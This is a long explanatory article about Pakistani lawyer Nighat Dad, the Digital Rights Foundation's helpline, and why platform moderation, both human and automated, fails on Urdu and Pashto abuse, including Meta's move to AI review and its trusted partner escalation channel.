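# Nighat Dad on platform accountability and automated moderation in Urdu and other non-English languages

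## Who Nighat Dad is and what she argues

Nighat Dad is a Pakistani lawyer who founded and directs the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF), a non-profit organisation that works on online harassment, privacy and free expression. She started Pakistan's first helpline for people facing abuse online. She accuses social media companies of failing to protect people who write in Urdu, Pashto and other languages besides English. Since 2020 she has sat on the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the Board, but it decides its cases independently.

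### Career

Dad comes from a village in Punjab and was the first woman in her family to study law. In *Skoll World Forum Interviews* (2024), she recalled representing women in custody, divorce and inheritance cases while fighting in the same courts for custody of her own son. Women then began telling her about online harassment and relatives who monitored their phones.

DRF grew out of that work, but its own documents give different starting years. Digital Rights Foundation's *Nighat Dad joins UN Secretary General's High-level Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives 2012, while the annual report for 2025, which Vaneeza Jawad compiled, dates the organisation's work from 2013.

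The helpline opened in December 2016. Accounts of its funding also differ. *Cyber Harassment in the Global South* (García, 2017), notes on a talk Dad gave at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, mentions a $5,000 grant from the Urgent Action Fund, whereas Sarwar Alam, writing in Eastern Eye, credits the 100,000 euros of the Human Rights Tulip, a Dutch award that Dad won in 2016. Both may be right, since the grant could have started the service and the prize sustained it. The organisers had expected perhaps a dozen calls a week and got 15 to 20 a day, more than a third of them from men. In 2025, by Jawad's count, the helpline took 3,012 new cases, 1,279 of them from men, and its total since opening passed 23,000.

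Dad's case against the platforms relies heavily on these calls. She told the Skoll interviewer that DRF collects data, analyses it and bases its lobbying on the results. The calls help show how moderation fails, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because people whose complaints Facebook resolved quickly have little reason to call.

Dad has sat on the Oversight Board since May 2020. Facebook picked four co-chairs, who worked with it to select 16 more members, according to its *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (2020). Dad was one of the 16, and *Get to Know Our Board Members* still listed her in April 2026. Members can serve up to three three-year terms, according to Carozza and San Martín in *Oversight Board Leadership Update*, so she could stay until 2029. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that Meta has committed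 money to the Board through 2028. Dad therefore criticises Meta from outside while helping to judge its decisions on a body that Meta pays for, and both roles are relevant when weighing what she says about the company.

Dad's third role was as a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on the international governance of AI, announced on 26 October 2023. She said she wanted to bring in the perspective of the "global majority", her usual term for the roughly 85 percent of humanity whose roots are African, Asian, Latin American, Indigenous or mixed. Tahaffuz's *Digital Rights in the Age of AI* (2026) describes her as a former member.

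### What moderation involves

Content moderation covers a platform's decisions to remove, restrict, label or leave up what users post. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a research paper on moderation in the Global South, says that most companies combine human reviewers with automated models. The automated part relies on classifiers. To build one, people label a large number of posts as breaking a rule or not, and a program adjusts itself until it can reproduce those labels. The classifier then scores new posts by how likely they are to break the rule. The company chooses cut-off points for these scores. It might delete posts with very high scores, send middling ones to a human and leave the rest alone.

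Any cut-off leaves up some posts that break the rules (under-enforcement) and removes some that do not (over-enforcement). Lowering the cut-off for deletion catches more abuse but also more innocent speech. Reducing both errors at once requires a classifier or reviewer that is better at telling abuse from innocent speech.

That is much harder in what researchers call a low-resource language. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), an American research and advocacy group, applies the term to languages with too little training data for accurate and equitable AI models. Even a language with tens of millions of speakers can qualify if it lacks usable digital text and labelled examples. Elswah notes in *Content Moderation in the Global South* that these languages also get less investment than English and a few European ones. She describes users who see harmless posts removed while hateful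 ones stay up, as one would expect from a system that cannot tell them apart.

### The Peshawar case

Dad's argument took shape around a blackmail case in Peshawar, a largely Pashto-speaking city in north-western Pakistan. Shahzad (2015) gave the police account in the Express Tribune article *Two arrested for blackmailing girls online*. In 2011 someone opened a Facebook account under a false name and posted photos and phone numbers of women at Edwardes College, and later at other colleges in the city. A college official alerted the Federal Investigation Agency (FIA) and suggested that the culprits had hacked the women's own accounts. The FIA got court permission to trace the Facebook account but could not because its creator had used a mobile phone. It had the account blocked, but the blackmailers reopened it and dared the agency to find them.

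By 2014 more young men had joined in and were demanding money to take pictures down. In August 2015 the FIA arrested two students, one of engineering and one of law. An official said both had confessed under questioning and then denied everything in court. The agency was investigating 50 blackmail cases against them.

Some of the Edwardes students had meanwhile gone to Dad. Business Recorder's *Consequences of online violence against women different in Pakistan* (2017), a summary of an interview she gave the Guardian, adds that the posts named the women and called them prostitutes, a detail Shahzad left out. Most of the victims paid. Those who complained to Facebook were told that the pages broke none of its rules, since the photos showed no nudity and the reviewers found nothing wrong with the text, which was in Pashto. In *Online harassment in Pakistan*, a January 2016 piece for Amnesty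 International, Dad wrote that this happened because Facebook's teams did not know the language. She lobbied the company, and the pages eventually came down.

The accounts differ on the order of events. Dad's piece puts the removal before the arrests, while the Business Recorder summary suggests that the pages were still up after them. Shahzad mentions neither Dad nor any refusal by Facebook, so the refusal rests on her word. Business Recorder also says the affair led Facebook to hire more native speakers as reviewers, but quotes nobody from the company to confirm it.

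Even so, two things went wrong in this case, and they call for different remedies. The first was language. A reviewer who could read Pashto would have seen a woman's phone number beside a claim that she sold sex, which is harassment under almost any set of rules. The second was the rule itself, if reviewers used nudity as the test of whether a picture could hurt someone. Chayn's *It's about consent, not content* describes a very similar page, possibly the same one, with photos of 150 girls supposedly from a local university in Peshawar. One of them was seventeen and not a student there. Her picture came from a friend's wedding, and everyone in it was fully covered. Campaigners call this image-based abuse, meaning the use of a person's pictures against them without consent, whether or not the pictures are sexual. Hiring reviewers who read Pashto does little to help in such cases if the rules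 cover only nudity.

In the Peshawar case, Dad blamed people at Facebook who could not read Pashto; she did not blame software. The case is therefore evidence about how well the company covered languages in 2015, and only indirectly about the automated systems she criticises today.

### The argument in four claims

Dad has made her case in talks, interviews and reports over about a decade, and parts of it come from her organisation rather than from her. Put together, it amounts to four claims:

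1. Platforms invest too little in moderation outside English.
2. As a result, their systems make more mistakes in other languages, both missing abuse and removing legitimate speech.
3. Users cannot properly see or contest the decisions.
4. Mistakes cost more where an accusation about honour, blasphemy or sect can get someone killed.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. A company might spend little on Urdu and still moderate it tolerably if a model trained mostly on other languages happened to work well in Urdu, or it might spend a great deal and moderate it badly.

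When discussing platforms' investment, Dad has mostly talked about motive. She told the Berkman Klein audience in 2017 that the companies' main job is business and making money from users' data. Another Digital Rights Foundation representative complains directly about budgets in *Gendered Slurs in Urdu*, a March 2025 article in the foundation's magazine, Digital 50.50, saying that platforms do not put enough into moderators or tools for regional languages. *Think Outside the Data* likewise found that companies often lack a financial incentive to invest in the Global South. A weak incentive makes underspending likely, but proving it would require figures on staff and spending by language.

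A second example of missed abuse, after Peshawar, comes from the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. It reported that a Facebook page in Urdu argued for punishing a woman for blasphemy, an offence that can carry the death penalty in Pakistan. Many users reported it, but Facebook gave its standard reply that the page broke no rules. The evidence of wrongful removal comes from DRF as an organisation. Digital Rights Foundation (2022) studied posts in Pashto and Dari after the Taliban took Kabul in 2021 and criticised what it called a "narrow securitized lens", meaning heavy-handed use of Facebook's policy on dangerous individuals and organisations and of similar rules elsewhere. People needed to be able to write about the Taliban, who were now the government of Afghanistan. Wrongful removals could happen because a crude filter cannot tell a news report or a complaint from an endorsement.

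Dad thus wants platforms to remove more of the content they now leave up and less of the content they now take down. These demands are compatible if the companies can improve their judgement. She has acknowledged the difficulty, telling the AHA Foundation, a women's rights group, that content moderation is "a tricky business".

Dad's complaint about opacity began with Facebook's community guidelines, which users in Pakistan could not read in their own languages in 2017. She counted translation among the small changes worth fighting for. She also said, according to García, that companies met each complaint with a promise to look into it. By 2025 she was worried about "often opaque collaborations between governments and platforms", as she told Dachwitz in the interview *How activists want to bring Global Majority perspectives into EU tech policy*. Users have even less chance of seeing these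 collaborations. Untranslated rules, unresolved complaints and private arrangements with governments are different problems, and progress on one does not necessarily solve the others.

Many cases show that online accusations can end in killing. In 2016 the social media star Qandeel Baloch was killed by her brother after a blogger published her real identity and television channels shamed her. In 2017 fellow students lynched a young man after a fake Facebook profile portrayed him as a blasphemer. Arab News' *Pakistan's 'honor killings' show women need digital skills* (2020) reported the shooting of two teenage sisters in North Waziristan after a video showed them with a man. In *How social media became a deadly trap for a minority group*, Kohari (2021) described the danger to Ahmadis, a religious minority who identify as Muslims but whom Pakistani law does not recognise as such. She wrote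 that a teenager shot Tahir Ahmad Naseem, who was born into the community, in a Peshawar court while Naseem was on trial for alleged blasphemy.

The stakes are clearly higher in Pakistan, but the platforms' share of the blame varies from case to case, and it is unclear how many of these deaths better moderation could have prevented. In the lynching case, taking down the fake profile promptly might have saved a life. Baloch, however, posted her own videos, and journalists exposed her. The Waziristan video falls between these two cases. A contributor to Digital 50.50, in Digital Rights Foundation's *One Size Fits All* (2026), argued that material in South Asia need not be sexual or violent to endanger a woman, only to offend against codes of honour. A moderator in another country would probably see only some young people together in such a video.

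### From harassment to AI governance

Dad's early statements were about whether women could go online at all. "When I fight for a woman's digital rights, I am fighting for equality," she said in her TED talk, *How Pakistani women are taking the internet back* (2017). When she joined the Oversight Board in 2020, she was asking for better laws and better channels for reporting content against women. By 2024 her method had changed. She told the Skoll interviewer she had once been "an activist shouting from the edges" but now worked with companies, because a successful complaint helps one person, while a changed policy can also help people in Bangladesh or Latin America. She added that generative AI was making existing problems worse.

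Dad told Dachwitz that DRF widened its focus after seeing governments in the region pass laws against online harms and then use them against dissenters. That left her wary of both the companies and the authorities that might regulate them.

In February 2025, she took part in a roundtable on using AI to protect democracies at the AI Action Summit in Paris. She said progress could not go forward "when we are not including diverse voices". She went further in her signed note in DRF's annual report for 2025, writing that AI governance without such voices "is not governance at all". She also repeated her older complaint that platforms had failed "repeatedly, and at scale" to moderate harm in languages other than English, or in crises when speed mattered most.

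A view about who designs these systems connects the two. People who do not speak Pashto wrote and applied the rules that failed the students in Peshawar, and Dad expects AI to repeat the pattern if the same sort of people build and govern it. That is plausible, but it is harder to check than her claims about moderation. Researchers can count moderation errors in Urdu, but it is much less clear how to show that a summit included enough perspectives or that including them changed the outcome.

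Digital Rights Foundation's *Archives for March 2026* (2026) summarises a podcast in which Dad discussed how AI hides harms and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for them. The foundation's *October 2026* (2026) reports that at the Mozilla Festival in Spain that autumn, she called for technology shaped by the communities it serves and for "principled engagement" with platforms. She cited the helpline, where callers get legal and emotional support in a language they speak, as an example of a system that already works.

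## How automated moderation fails in Urdu and Pashto

In August 2024 the Pakistani journalist Ramna Saeed covered a march for minority rights, and a Turkish outlet's Urdu service posted her report on Facebook. Supporters of a right-wing party filled the comments with slurs in Urdu and Punjabi. Saeed told Digital Rights Foundation's magazine that she did not report the comments because she expected the language barrier to make reporting pointless. She asked her employer to delete some of them instead.

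On a large platform, a comment like these may go through automated detection, ranking, translation and human review before anyone decides whether it breaks a rule. It can be missed at any step.

### From detection to decision

The classifier that first scores a comment is limited by the shortage of labelled examples and by who labels them. In *Think Outside the Data*, a researcher who works on Tamil, a South Asian language, gave the example of the comment "you are my sweetheart". Gig workers, who are usually men, would rate it harmless, but women who had been harassed online recognised it as part of a familiar pattern. A classifier trained on the men's labels will let the comment through.

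Many Pakistanis type Urdu in Latin letters and mix in English words. This Roman Urdu has no standard spelling, so one insult can be spelled many ways, each too rare in the training data for a classifier to learn well. Researchers in *Think Outside the Data* said that common data-collection tools mistake romanised or mixed text for English, and that language-identification software confuses Urdu with Arabic and Farsi because the scripts overlap. If a platform's software makes these mistakes, it may apply the wrong classifier or send the post to a reviewer who cannot read it.

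Another problem is how models read words. A program called a tokeniser cuts each sentence into pieces that occur often in the training text, and when most of that text is English, the pieces suit English. A linguist who works on Quechua, an Indigenous language of the Andes, said that such programs cut Quechua words in the wrong places and leave meaningless fragments. A tokeniser based on Quechua grammar improved results significantly, which suggests that more data is not the only remedy. Quechua has much longer words than Urdu, so the damage in Urdu is probably smaller, though irregular Roman Urdu spellings could cause similar errors. Companies also moderate video largely through captions and transcripts, so a spoken threat in Pashto may go unnoticed if software garbles the transcript.

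Users can still report a comment that the classifier misses, but Saeed did not, and many others give up. Anam Baloch's 2026 study for the foundation, *Digital Threats Against At-Risk Communities in Pakistan*, described people who collect screenshots, fill in forms, appeal, get inconsistent results and eventually stop reporting.

Platforms receive more reports than people can read, so they rank them, typically by how serious the suspected violation is, how likely it is and how fast the post is spreading. The likelihood estimate may come from the same software that misread the post. A post can also endanger a woman without spreading fast if her relatives see it. Some complaints never reach a person. After two cases about AI-generated explicit images of women, the Oversight Board urged Meta to stop automatically closing appeals about image-based sexual abuse. Digital Rights Foundation's magazine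 reported that in one of the cases, Instagram left up a fake nude of an Indian public figure despite user reports, and Meta later admitted the mistake.

A reviewer who does get the comment may see it only in English. According to another contributor to Digital Rights Foundation's magazine, platforms often machine-translate posts before review and do not tell moderators what the original language was. Translation can easily hide some Urdu insults. *Badchalan* once meant "misbehaved" but now calls a woman promiscuous, and *tawaif*, once the word for a courtesan skilled in music and dance, is now a slur. If the translation gives the older meaning, the reviewer has little reason to act on the comment.

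Companies have too few reviewers who know the language. Sadaf Khan, who co-founded the Pakistani group Media Matters for Democracy, told the magazine that companies employ moderators with expertise in local languages, but not enough to review everything. In *Think Outside the Data*, one industry practitioner recalled a company with only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring. Another said their company had Kenyan moderators label posts in Swahili dialects they did not understand.

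Even a fluent reviewer must judge intent, because Meta bans slurs but allows them when someone is condemning abuse or using the word about themselves. Some abuse would stay up even with a perfect Urdu classifier, because the rules permit it. In January 2025 Meta loosened its policy on hateful conduct, and users may now call women household objects or property.

### An ordinary photograph

In a hypothetical case, a photograph shows a student at a cousin's wedding, fully dressed and standing beside a man. A friend posts it with a row of hearts. A week later, a stranger reposts it with her full name, her neighbourhood and a line in Urdu asking whether her brothers know who the man is.

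An image classifier trained to find nudity gives both posts a score near zero. The stranger's caption contains no slur or explicit threat, so a text classifier is likely to pass it too. Even an accurate translation reads like a nosy question. A reviewer abroad might at most object to the personal details, while a reader in her town would take the post as a call for her family to punish her.

According to Digital Rights Foundation's magazine, Amna Baig, who leads the Gender Protection Unit in Islamabad, cited leaked photos of women in "half-sleeves" or in public places that moderators did not treat as harmful. Such photos make up a large part of the helpline's work. Between May 2024 and December 2025, Baloch counted 514 complaints from women and trans women about misused or manipulated images, against 270 about intimate images shared or threatened without consent. The larger category includes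 deepfakes, some perhaps sexual, so not all 514 complaints involved ordinary photographs.

The foundation's May 2026 report concluded that moderation in Pakistan is "more of a context problem, rather than a language problem". Baloch reasoned that harassers rely on slang, religious insinuation and references to local politics. To understand these, a moderator has to know which identities are vulnerable and what a community will not forgive. For example, a competent translator would correctly render *gustakh* as "insolent", but in Pakistan the word can also mark someone as having insulted Islam, an accusation that can get a person killed.

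This is an informed judgement by people who handle such complaints every day, but the report did not measure it. The report sorts its 5,041 helpline cases by type of complaint, such as hacking or blackmail, not by why a platform failed to act. The rest of the evidence is 76 survey responses, mostly about the helpline's own service, and five interviews. Moderators also still need to know the language, since one who cannot read Pashto, as in the Peshawar case, cannot assess the context. The finding's main implication is that better translation alone will not get the wedding photograph taken down.

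### Evidence from other languages

*Think Outside the Data*, the most detailed academic account of these failures, covers Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, but not Urdu or Pashto. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 specialists in the four languages. Fifteen were native speakers of one of them, and four had worked on trust and safety at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. The interviewees traced errors to every stage of building a classifier, from collecting posts to training the model.

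Elswah also wrote the Center for Democracy & Technology's comparison, which covers the same four languages. The two studies' findings agree, but they are not independent confirmation of each other because the studies share an author and a set of languages.

The findings on mixed-language posts, unreliable language identification and weak commercial incentives are all likely to apply to Urdu. Those on very long words apply less. Hindi is a closer comparison because it shares its grammar and much of its everyday vocabulary with Urdu. *Think Outside the Data* cites earlier work by Udupa, Maronikolakis and Wisiorek on Google's Perspective API, a tool that scores how toxic a comment is. They found that it underestimated toxicity in Hindi and Swahili and was more accurate on similar content in English and German.

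The interview evidence is also dated, because the interviewees had mostly used models such as mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which are much weaker than the large language models that platforms now deploy. Some said that large language models also misjudge mixed-language posts, but interviews cannot establish how often. Measuring that would require running a current model on a large sample of Urdu posts labelled by Pakistani readers.

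### The 87 percent figure

Critics who say that platforms neglect languages other than English often cite an 87 percent figure from internal Facebook documents that the former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, but they disagree about what it measures. TIME reported that 87 percent of Facebook's budget for time spent classifying misinformation went to the United States, although North America had only about 10 percent of daily users. Ranking Digital Rights (2021), which grades technology companies on human rights, described the figure more broadly as a share of the budget for combating misinformation. By 2026, a contributor to Digital Rights Foundation's magazine was describing it as the share spent on English-language content, and compared it with the 9 percent of users who posted in English.

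TIME's version is the narrowest and probably the closest to the document. Time spent classifying misinformation does not measure work on harassment or hate speech. A split by country also differs from a split by language, since the American share includes Spanish posts from Texas and excludes English posts from Lahore. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), citing a 2020 summary, reported a slightly different split, with 84 percent of efforts against misinformation going to the United States. Facebook responded that it had made progress and that native speakers reviewed content in more than 70 languages.

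Both figures show a very large imbalance, which supports Dad's claim about underinvestment for one kind of work in about 2020. Neither figure shows what Facebook spent on Urdu then, or what Meta spends now.

### The foundation's own samples

The Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) has collected examples of abuse in Pakistan after several crises. The largest sample dates from May 2025, when India struck sites in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. DRF's *Digital Battlegrounds* (2025), which Dad edited, covers 295 posts about the conflict from X, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, dated 7 to 20 May. Three researchers classed 73 of them, or 25 percent, as disinformation, abuse or hate speech aimed at women and gender minorities.

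Many of these posts joked about rape or about women as *maal-e-ghanimat*, "spoils of war". Pakistani users applied the phrase to Shivangi Singh, an Indian pilot whom they falsely claimed Pakistan had captured. The phrase also appears in ordinary writing about early Islamic history, so a filter that removed every use would delete a lot of harmless text. The researchers reported that slurs in Hindi, Urdu and Punjabi mostly stayed up.

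Fakes from the same conflict were hard to spot without knowing the language. In an interview with the Australian broadcaster ABC, which RNZ (2025) republished, Dad described a deepfake video with nearly perfect lip movements. She said only the dialect of Urdu and a few mispronounced words gave it away.

In June 2025 a man murdered Sana Yousaf, a 17-year-old social media personality. Digital Rights Foundation's *Viral Misogyny and the Killing of Sana Yousaf* (2025) is a case study of the online reaction. Users praised the killer, blamed Yousaf and made deepfakes in which she appeared to excuse him. Dad told DW that many women influencers reported victim-blaming comments and profiles that glorified the murder. Months later, according to the foundation's *When Digital Violence Outlives Women* (2025), Yousaf's content was still circulating, often with hostile comments underneath.

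Generative AI had made such material much quicker to produce by June 2026, when Muntaha Zahra, a seven-year-old girl in the city of Sargodha, was raped and murdered. Digital Rights Foundation's *Violation Even After Death* examined more than 60 posts and comments on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. It found over 20 TikTok accounts devoted to the case, which posted at least four or five AI-generated videos a day. The videos used the child's likeness, and many invited sympathy for the suspect. Some accounts were new, while others had switched from unrelated AI content.

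These studies show that abuse stayed online long enough for researchers to find it, but not what share of abuse the platforms missed. A miss rate is the number of rule-breaking posts left up divided by all rule-breaking posts, including those already removed, which researchers browsing a live platform never see. If all 73 posts from the conflict broke the rules, the miss rate would be about 91 percent if platforms had deleted only seven other rule-breaking posts, and about 0.1 percent if they had deleted 73,000. Some of the 73 may also have been offensive without breaking any rule. The 25 percent is therefore the share of abuse in one collection of posts about the war, not a measure of how accurate moderation was.

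A better test of moderation starts with a known number of violations. The Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of digital rights groups, describes one such test in its essay *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. In 2024, investigators submitted 22 hateful advertisements to Meta in Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada, Bengali and English, and the company approved 14 of them, a miss rate of 64 percent. However, the sample is tiny and contains no Urdu, and Meta may screen advertisements differently from ordinary posts.

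The closest figure for Pashto is an estimate for Afghanistan, where Pashto and Dari are the main languages. CBS News reported that a Facebook researcher estimated the company caught less than 1 percent of hate speech posted there. Facebook called the leaked research a "curated selection" that did not fairly represent its work. The estimate is also at least five years old, which makes it weaker evidence of how Facebook's moderation performs now.

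### Legitimate posts at risk

Stricter filtering removes more legitimate speech, most clearly in posts that use the Arabic word *shaheed*, which is also common in Urdu. English speakers usually translate it as "martyr", but people use it for those killed in accidents or crimes as well as for militants. Pakistanis use it for soldiers killed on duty and for Benazir Bhutto, the assassinated former prime minister.

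Meta treated the word *shaheed* as praise whenever a post applied it to someone on its list of dangerous individuals, and removed the post. The company told the Oversight Board that *shaheed* probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase. In a policy opinion of March 2024, the Board called this a disproportionate restriction on speech and asked Meta to end the blanket ban. It said Meta should remove such posts only if they also showed signs of violence or broke another rule. Dad was a Board member at the time, but the opinion can't be attributed to her personally.

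The Board took a similar view of context in a Pakistani case that May. A news outlet had posted a video of a politician telling parliament, in Urdu, that the country would not recover until it hanged public officials. He compared this to an ancient Egyptian custom of human sacrifice. Meta's automated systems flagged the video repeatedly and its reviewers disagreed, but the company eventually left it up. The Board upheld that decision, reading the speech as a figurative attack on the political class that voters were entitled to hear about.

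A system that matches words to rules would plausibly have removed this speech and kept the wedding photograph. Both mistakes come from ignoring who is speaking, to whom and about what, so a better grasp of context could reduce both. A longer list of banned Urdu words would leave up fewer harmful posts but wrongly remove more legitimate ones.

### Meta's move to AI review

Meta says its software can now understand context in this way. In March, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced more advanced systems that cover languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Meta said the systems could follow regional slang and code words and would replace older methods only after outperforming them in every test. The same day, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would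 cut its use of contractors who review posts.

Language models had already taken over about half of the requests that once went to human moderators at Meta, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarised a Financial Times investigation. Meta aimed to pass 90 percent for some types of content by the end of 2026.

This could help Urdu speakers, because a large language model can read Urdu, Roman Urdu and English in the same sentence and can review posts at night without extra staff. Even a mediocre model may be better than a reviewer who cannot read the post. Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 percent more violations.

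Several Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's automated systems handle nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave up (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They described "skeleton teams" at half or two-thirds of their former size and said users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed. Meta replied that people can appeal. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That rise may partly reflect more people reporting to the group.

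*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, a heise online article, reported that the models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If those reviewers misjudged Urdu posts, the models could repeat the same errors faster than the reviewers made them.

APC fears a repeat of earlier disasters in South Asia. In its essay, it recalls that Facebook had only two people reviewing Sinhala posts before the 2018 anti-Muslim riots in Sri Lanka, and says that Urdu posts inciting violence in Pakistan often stay up despite user reports. These cases show the harm weak moderation can do, but they happened under the older mix of human reviewers and simpler classifiers, so they do not show that the new systems are worse.

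Neither Meta's March announcement nor its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives moderation accuracy by language. The announcement's detailed results cover scams, sexual solicitation and the impersonation of public figures, but not harassment or hate speech. The report puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1 percent of all content, but with hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, that could still mean a hundred million or more mistakes.

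A worldwide average can hide worse performance in Urdu. Suppose that Urdu made up 2 percent of decisions, that people erred equally often in every language, and that in Urdu the new systems made 50 percent more mistakes than people did. An improvement of about 14 percent in all other languages would still produce Meta's 13 percent average. Meta says it checks each model against its most experienced reviewers before deployment, so it could publish the same comparison for Urdu and Pashto if it has experienced reviewers in those languages.

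## How trusted partners report abuse, and how platforms respond

When software and reviewers both miss a harmful post, the victim can still turn to an organisation that can report it directly to the platform. Several companies let selected outside groups, known as trusted partners, report posts and accounts through a dedicated channel. DRF is one of them, and its helpline sends these reports, called escalations, on behalf of callers.

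### From the helpline to the platform

If the student in the wedding photograph wants help from DRF, she can call its helpline on weekdays from nine to five, or someone else can call for her. Sarwar, Sajjad and Basit (2026), in *Annual Report Digital Security Helpline*, counted 491 cases in 2025 in which someone called on another person's behalf. In one of them, a woman's former partner had posted her pictures on TikTok with insulting captions, and she was so afraid that her brother made the first call.

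An analyst would ask whether the student had already reported the post, because DRF escalates mainly when ordinary reporting is unavailable, does not work or ends in a vague answer. The analyst would then look for a rule the post breaks, perhaps one against harassment or publishing personal details. The escalation would include the link, screenshots and an explanation of how people in her town would read the caption.

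If the post was on Facebook or Instagram, the escalation would go to a Meta team that works around the clock. Meta described the team's process to Internews, an international media non-profit and itself a trusted partner, for *Safety at Stake* (2023), a review of the programme. Meta said staff deal first with anything that might cause imminent harm, bring in a native speaker if the post is not in English, and consult the people who write Meta's rules if the case is unclear. It said it did not use automation to assess these reports. The student would therefore get a reviewer who knows Urdu and an explanation of the local meaning, both of which ordinary reporting often lacks. Meta has since begun moving much of its other moderation to AI, so this process may have changed.

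Meta then acts on the post or refuses, and tells the partner. After a refusal, DRF can send more evidence and ask again.

Even a successful escalation may not end the abuse. Sarwar and colleagues describe a journalist whose name and photographs appeared on fake accounts in 2021. The federal cybercrime agency kept her complaint open for nearly a year, then closed it because it could not trace the accounts. DRF helped get platforms to remove content, but this did not stop the person posting it, and the problem returned in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

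### What a partner can and cannot do

Meta's *Bringing local context to our global standards* (2023) describes the programme as a way to prevent harm, spot worrying trends and improve the company's policies. Meta looks for organisations that have experience monitoring social media and are interested in Meta's rules. Partners advise on policy, and they can report posts, accounts, pages and groups or ask Meta to restore accounts it disabled by mistake. Meta relies on them to apply its rule against false claims that could lead to violence, since its own staff may not know whether a rumour is false or how dangerous it is locally.

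Partners cannot remove content themselves or override a rule. Meta told Internews that it does not take down everything partners report, because "our policies dictate what is and isn't removed". A partner can explain why the wedding photograph is dangerous, but this will help only if a rule covers that danger and the reviewer accepts the explanation.

### The 2025 record

The helpline handled 3,012 new cases and 776 follow-ups in 2025. Of the new cases, 2,586 involved online harassment and 159 involved children, up 28 percent in a year. DRF sent 221 escalations, 133 of them to Meta's platforms. Those 133 seem to consist of 60 for Facebook, 52 for Instagram, four for WhatsApp and 17 for material posted on more than one of them.

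DRF uses Meta's channel heavily. Its 133 escalations come to about 11 a month, while the average partner sent about two a month in early 2023, based on the totals Meta gave Internews.

Sarwar and colleagues give the following response times:

| Platform | Average (days) | Median (days) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 5.4 | 3 |
| Instagram | 6.1 | 3 |
| WhatsApp | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| TikTok | 1.6 | 1 |
| X | 2 | 2 |
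| YouTube | 2.4 | 3 |

The median is the middle value when all the waits are in order of length. DRF includes it because platforms usually measure their own performance that way, but warns that it hides the worst cases. If a platform answered nine escalations in 3 days each and a tenth in 34, the median would be 3 days and the average 6.1, the same as Instagram's figures. The median would still be 3 days if the tenth answer took a year.

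A few long waits are enough to produce such a gap. If DRF did send Instagram 52 escalations, two waits of 84 days and 50 of 3 days would give that average and that median. DRF reports that some cases took 28 to 90 days or longer, by which time everyone the student fears may have seen the photograph.

Neither measure fully captures unanswered reports, which have no response time, or shows whether a report succeeded. YouTube, for example, replied reasonably quickly but rejected a high proportion of DRF's escalations, usually with a standard message that the content broke no rules. DRF insists that the content did break them, and says that repeated follow-ups with more context, including references to Pakistani law, rarely helped.

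It is hard to tell who was right without seeing the posts. Some of DRF's escalations in 2025 concerned defamation, which a platform cannot easily judge without knowing whether the claim is true. Companies also have reason to be careful about removing posts for breaking local laws, since governments can use such laws against critics. Neither point excuses a standard reply, which leaves DRF unable to tell whether it chose the wrong rule, it sent too little evidence or the reviewer misunderstood the post.

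TikTok did better, resolving most of DRF's escalations, and WhatsApp resolved all of the few it received. In January 2026, TikTok also restored the account of Bisan Odeh, a well-known journalist in Gaza, on the day the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh raised the case, according to the group's *2026 Mid-Year Report* (2026). The two organisations' experiences are consistent, though a famous journalist may get faster service than an unknown student.

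### Meta's programme since 2023

Internews interviewed or surveyed 24 of Meta's 465 trusted partners for its 2023 review. Almost all those interviewed had waited more than a month for an answer at least once, and more than a third had waited several months. Internews itself reported incitement against LGBT people on 21 June 2022, and Meta replied 232 days later that the posts broke no rules. One partner said reports about gender-based violence usually took much longer than those about activists, and often got no answer.

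Meta's response times also varied by country. After the Russian invasion of 2022, partners in Ukraine usually got replies within 72 hours, while those in Ethiopia waited weeks or months for answers to similar reports about the war in Tigray. Internews concluded that Meta could work quickly when it assigned enough people. Outside Ukraine, partners who messaged someone they knew at the company on WhatsApp or Signal got the best results.

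Meta blamed the pandemic for poor service between 2019 and 2021 and said it now expected to deal with most reports in one to five days. It also objected that the review's sample was too small to give an accurate picture of the programme. That is a fair point, since the review covered 5 percent of partners, all already known to Internews. But Internews had asked Meta to tell the other partners about the review, and Meta had refused. Meta also declined to give average response times, which could have settled much of the dispute.

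In a case from Haiti, a trusted partner reported a video of people trying to break into a police cell and lynch a prisoner, and Meta took eight days to remove it. The Oversight Board took up the case and recommended that Meta assess how promptly and effectively it handled partners' reports. Meta later said in *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025) that its median response time had fallen from 1.02 days in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.87 in the same quarter of 2024. The share of cases it resolved within five days rose from 69 to 81 percent, even though partners reported about four times as much content.

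This is a real improvement, but it does not rule out the experiences that Internews recorded. Meta gives a median of 1.02 days for the same quarter in which Internews sent the report that took 232 days to answer. Meta has not published an average or a longest wait, and its regional figures group Pakistan with the rest of Asia. It also does not say how often it agreed with partners, although the Board had asked about effectiveness as well as speed.

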